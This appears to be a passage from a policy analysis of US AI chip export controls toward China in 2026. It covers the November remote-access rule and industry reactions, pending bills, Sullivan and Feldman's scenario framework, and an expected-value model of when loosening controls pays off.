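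China can use its rare earth exports to retaliate if the US tightens controls again. In November 2026, more than a year into the truce, shipments to the US were still far below their level before the trade war escalated, AsiaOne reports. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, said of China's approach that "they won't fulfil their side of a promise all at once." Holding back deliveries preserves some of China's leverage in case Washington takes a harder line. MP Materials' large magnet factory won't start commissioning until late 2028, so China will have strong leverage for at least as long as an H200 delivered today is useful for frontier training.

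### The tightening of November 2026

The remote-access rule is the best available test of whether Washington can change direction, though it is only a few weeks old. Deciding to issue the rule took far longer than writing it. According to Gear Live, the House voted 369 to 22 in January for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over remote use of controlled chips. BIS issued its rule ten months later. Officials also disagreed about Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four departments had wanted it on the Entity List for months, but that "Commerce has the pen" (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia's interim CEO Colette Kress takes on export compliance*).

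BIS announced the rule on 16 November, after an unexpected event broke the deadlock. It would be unwise to count on another such event coming in time.

Companies reacted to the rule within days, and often did more than it required. Nvidia reportedly told manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia (Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To 4 South-East Asian Countries* (2026)). Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Dell and Supermicro told customers in those countries they could not ship servers already on order, that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and that banks had paused loans for such projects. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled by early December (AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026)).

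Most of these companies still had weeks to apply for a licence, since the deadline for existing services is 17 February 2027. Lenders and suppliers evidently did not want to wait for the outcome. The American exporters in Crosignani's study behaved similarly when they dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list. Fear makes tightening work faster, but it also harms customers in Southeast Asia who have no Chinese tenants.

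Chinese developers have fewer options. DeepSeek and Moonshot now have more money than compute to spend it on, according to the summary of *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (Leong, 2026), an interview with The Information's Asia bureau chief. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese labs may move training to China and run their finished models abroad. This would make sense because running a model is easier to spread over several small sites than training one, although BIS adds together sites that work as a unit. Moving training to China would also make the H200s there and in Hong Kong more valuable. The administration has closed one route to American compute, but its licensing policy for the H200 still stands, so some demand could shift from rented chips, which Washington can cut off, to purchased ones, which it can't.

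The rule also has gaps. BIS traditionally controls the movement of goods, and remote access doesn't move any, so the rule works by threatening an operator's supply of new chips. That threat is serious for a company that wants next year's Nvidia chips but weaker for one that already has enough. Nanos and colleagues also note that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January, according to Morrison Foerster, and the threshold is an obvious target for lobbying.

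Beijing answered with two statements on 17 November. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quotes the foreign ministry accusing Washington of "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of American law against business between other countries. The commerce ministry was more specific, asking for a return to consultation and promising countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way" (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). The truce expires on 10 January, more than a month before data centres must have licences, so Beijing can wait to see how strictly BIS applies the rule before responding further.

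Congress may make the next change harder to reverse. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (2026), Dylan Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected the Remote Access Security Act or something like it to advance, but warned that poorly designed restrictions would damage American interests. The Senate had not voted on its version by the summer. The MATCH Act would press allies to adopt American limits on chipmaking tools. Two earlier proposals deal with chip sales directly. The SAFE CHIPS Act of December 2025 would require the Commerce Department, for 30 months, to refuse licences for chips better than those it allowed at the time. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block chip sales, as it can with weapons sales.

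A law of this kind would reassure allies that Washington won't bargain the controls away next spring. It would also stop a president from offering chips in return for magnets. But Congress would probably be slow to amend it if the controls turned out to be mistaken.

### Three questions about the future of AI

Whether a year's delay in tightening matters depends on what AI does during that year. Jake Sullivan, whose case for strict controls appears above, and Tal Feldman, a Yale law student who has built AI systems for the government, offer a way of thinking about this in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay first published in *Foreign Affairs*. They ask three questions:

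- Will AI accelerate towards superintelligence, meaning systems that far outpace humans and can improve themselves, or will it reach limits, at least for a while, and stay uneven?
- Will breakthroughs be easy or hard to copy?
- Is China racing for the frontier, or concentrating on adoption in the expectation that it can imitate later?

Two answers to each question make eight possible worlds. The essay's advice on technology controls differs a great deal between them.

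| AI progress | Copying | China | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain as far as officials can enforce them |
| Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect models, compute and talent; keep China from buying failed AI companies' intellectual property |
| Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Controls buy time, unless China has a good supply of its own chips |
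| Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to strengthen defences; compete to spread American systems |
| Limited | Hard | Racing | Keep controls, without obstructing American sales to other countries |
| Limited | Hard | Not racing | Share access with partners but keep critical parts at home |
| Limited | Easy | Racing | Controls help less and may even harm the spread of American systems |
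| Limited | Easy | Not racing | Concentrate on becoming the default supplier, as in the contest over 5G |

Sullivan and Feldman want officials to choose one world as a base case, test each policy against it, and then ask which policies they could reverse if that choice proved wrong. They don't say which world is most likely, but they concede that policy affects which world emerges, since loosening export controls makes catching up easier.

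In February 2026, Brookings used the same framework to defend the H200 decision, arguing that AI scaling had "hit a wall", so superintelligence was not close and the strictest controls were no longer justified. The reasoning is sound if its premise is true, but later progress contradicts it. Between February and April, the best American score on Epoch's index rose at nearly twice its usual pace.

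The other two questions have mixed answers. Chinese labs match American models within months, so models seem fairly easy to copy, but nobody has yet copied an EUV machine well enough to use it in production. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes China's aims as "a messy and still-developing mix". Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks, is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it does not guide Chinese developers the way it does those in Silicon Valley. But Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence first.

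### When a short lead could be decisive

A lead of a few months is mostly unimportant under steady progress, but it could matter more if AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. Better models then produce better research, which leads to still better models, and each step takes less time than the one before.

A lead that stays constant in months can become much larger in performance if progress speeds up. In an invented example, two labs follow the same path, with one six months behind the other. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is always twice as good. If the first doubling takes six months but each later one takes 20% less time than the last, the leader is twice as good after six months, about four times as good after 20 months and about 11 times as good after 25.

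Compute would matter more in such a period because it would determine how many AI researchers a country could run at once, and imported chips would directly increase that number. The leader might also use its advantage to stop others from catching up, for example by finding weaknesses in their computer networks. Sullivan and Feldman write that in the extreme case the lead could reinforce itself until catching up was impossible, though they don't assume this would happen.

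In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations writes that superintelligence could arrive within three to five years if models keep improving predictably with scale, as many leaders of frontier labs believe they will. Some of the chips exported today would still be in use then.

The main reply is that capability spreads. Even during rapid progress, a follower could steal a model's weights, train on its answers or work out how to match a result once it knows the result is possible. In the example above, a follower that copied the leader's model every few months would never fall behind by a factor of 11. CNAS seems to take this possibility seriously, since it advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first.

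CNAS also argues that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". A country would have to turn AGI into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost, and some of that could prove unworkable. New weapons, for instance, need factories and testing, which take time even if the weapons can be designed quickly.

These are good reasons to doubt that a six-month lead would be decisive, but it might still matter. Copying is easiest when the leader sells access to its best model. A lab whose models were speeding up its own research might keep them to itself, and then followers would have no answers from those models to train on. They would still have their own compute, so how much the lead mattered would depend partly on how many chips they had.

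### At what odds loosening pays

A simple calculation shows how much the decision depends on this disagreement. Suppose loosening gains the United States G if no decisive period comes while the exported goods are still useful, and loses it L if one does. G could include revenue and Chinese concessions. L is only the extra harm that the exports cause, so it is small for a few thousand chips and larger for a million. If p is the probability of a decisive period in that time, the expected result is:

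(1 − p) × G − p × L

Loosening controls has a positive expected value only if the probability of a loss, p, is below G ÷ (G + L), where L is the size of the loss and G is the gain if it is avoided. If L is nine times G, the threshold is 10%. If they are equal, it is 50%.

Nobody knows G or L, so the numbers are only illustrative, but they help explain why intelligent people disagree so sharply. A decisive period requires AI to accelerate and breakthroughs to be hard to copy. Someone who puts the chance of acceleration in the next few years at 40%, and the chance that copying would then be hard at 25%, gets exactly 10% (0.4 × 0.25). A slightly different estimate for copying would reverse the recommendation.

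How long an export stays useful also matters. Suppose a decisive period has a 3% chance of beginning in any given year, and L is nine times G in every case.

| Export | Useful or irrevocable for | Chance of a decisive period in that time | Below 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented compute that Washington can cut off | 1 year | 3% | Yes |
| AI chips | 4 years | 11% | No |
| Chipmaking tools | 15 years | 37% | No |

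In reality, L would differ between the three. For tools, L would probably be larger if the decisive period came late, after China had used them to build up its own production, and smaller if it came next year, before they had produced many chips. A shorter service life for AI chips would help the case for selling them. If they lasted three years, the probability would drop to about 9%, which is just low enough to support selling them.

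Tightening again can also reduce L. If Washington could avoid two-thirds of the loss by acting at the first sign of acceleration, L would fall from nine times G to three times G, and loosening would be worthwhile at any probability below 25%. But officials would have to recognise the sign, agree on what it meant and act in time. In 2026 they needed at least ten months to close a loophole, even though almost the whole House had already voted to close it.
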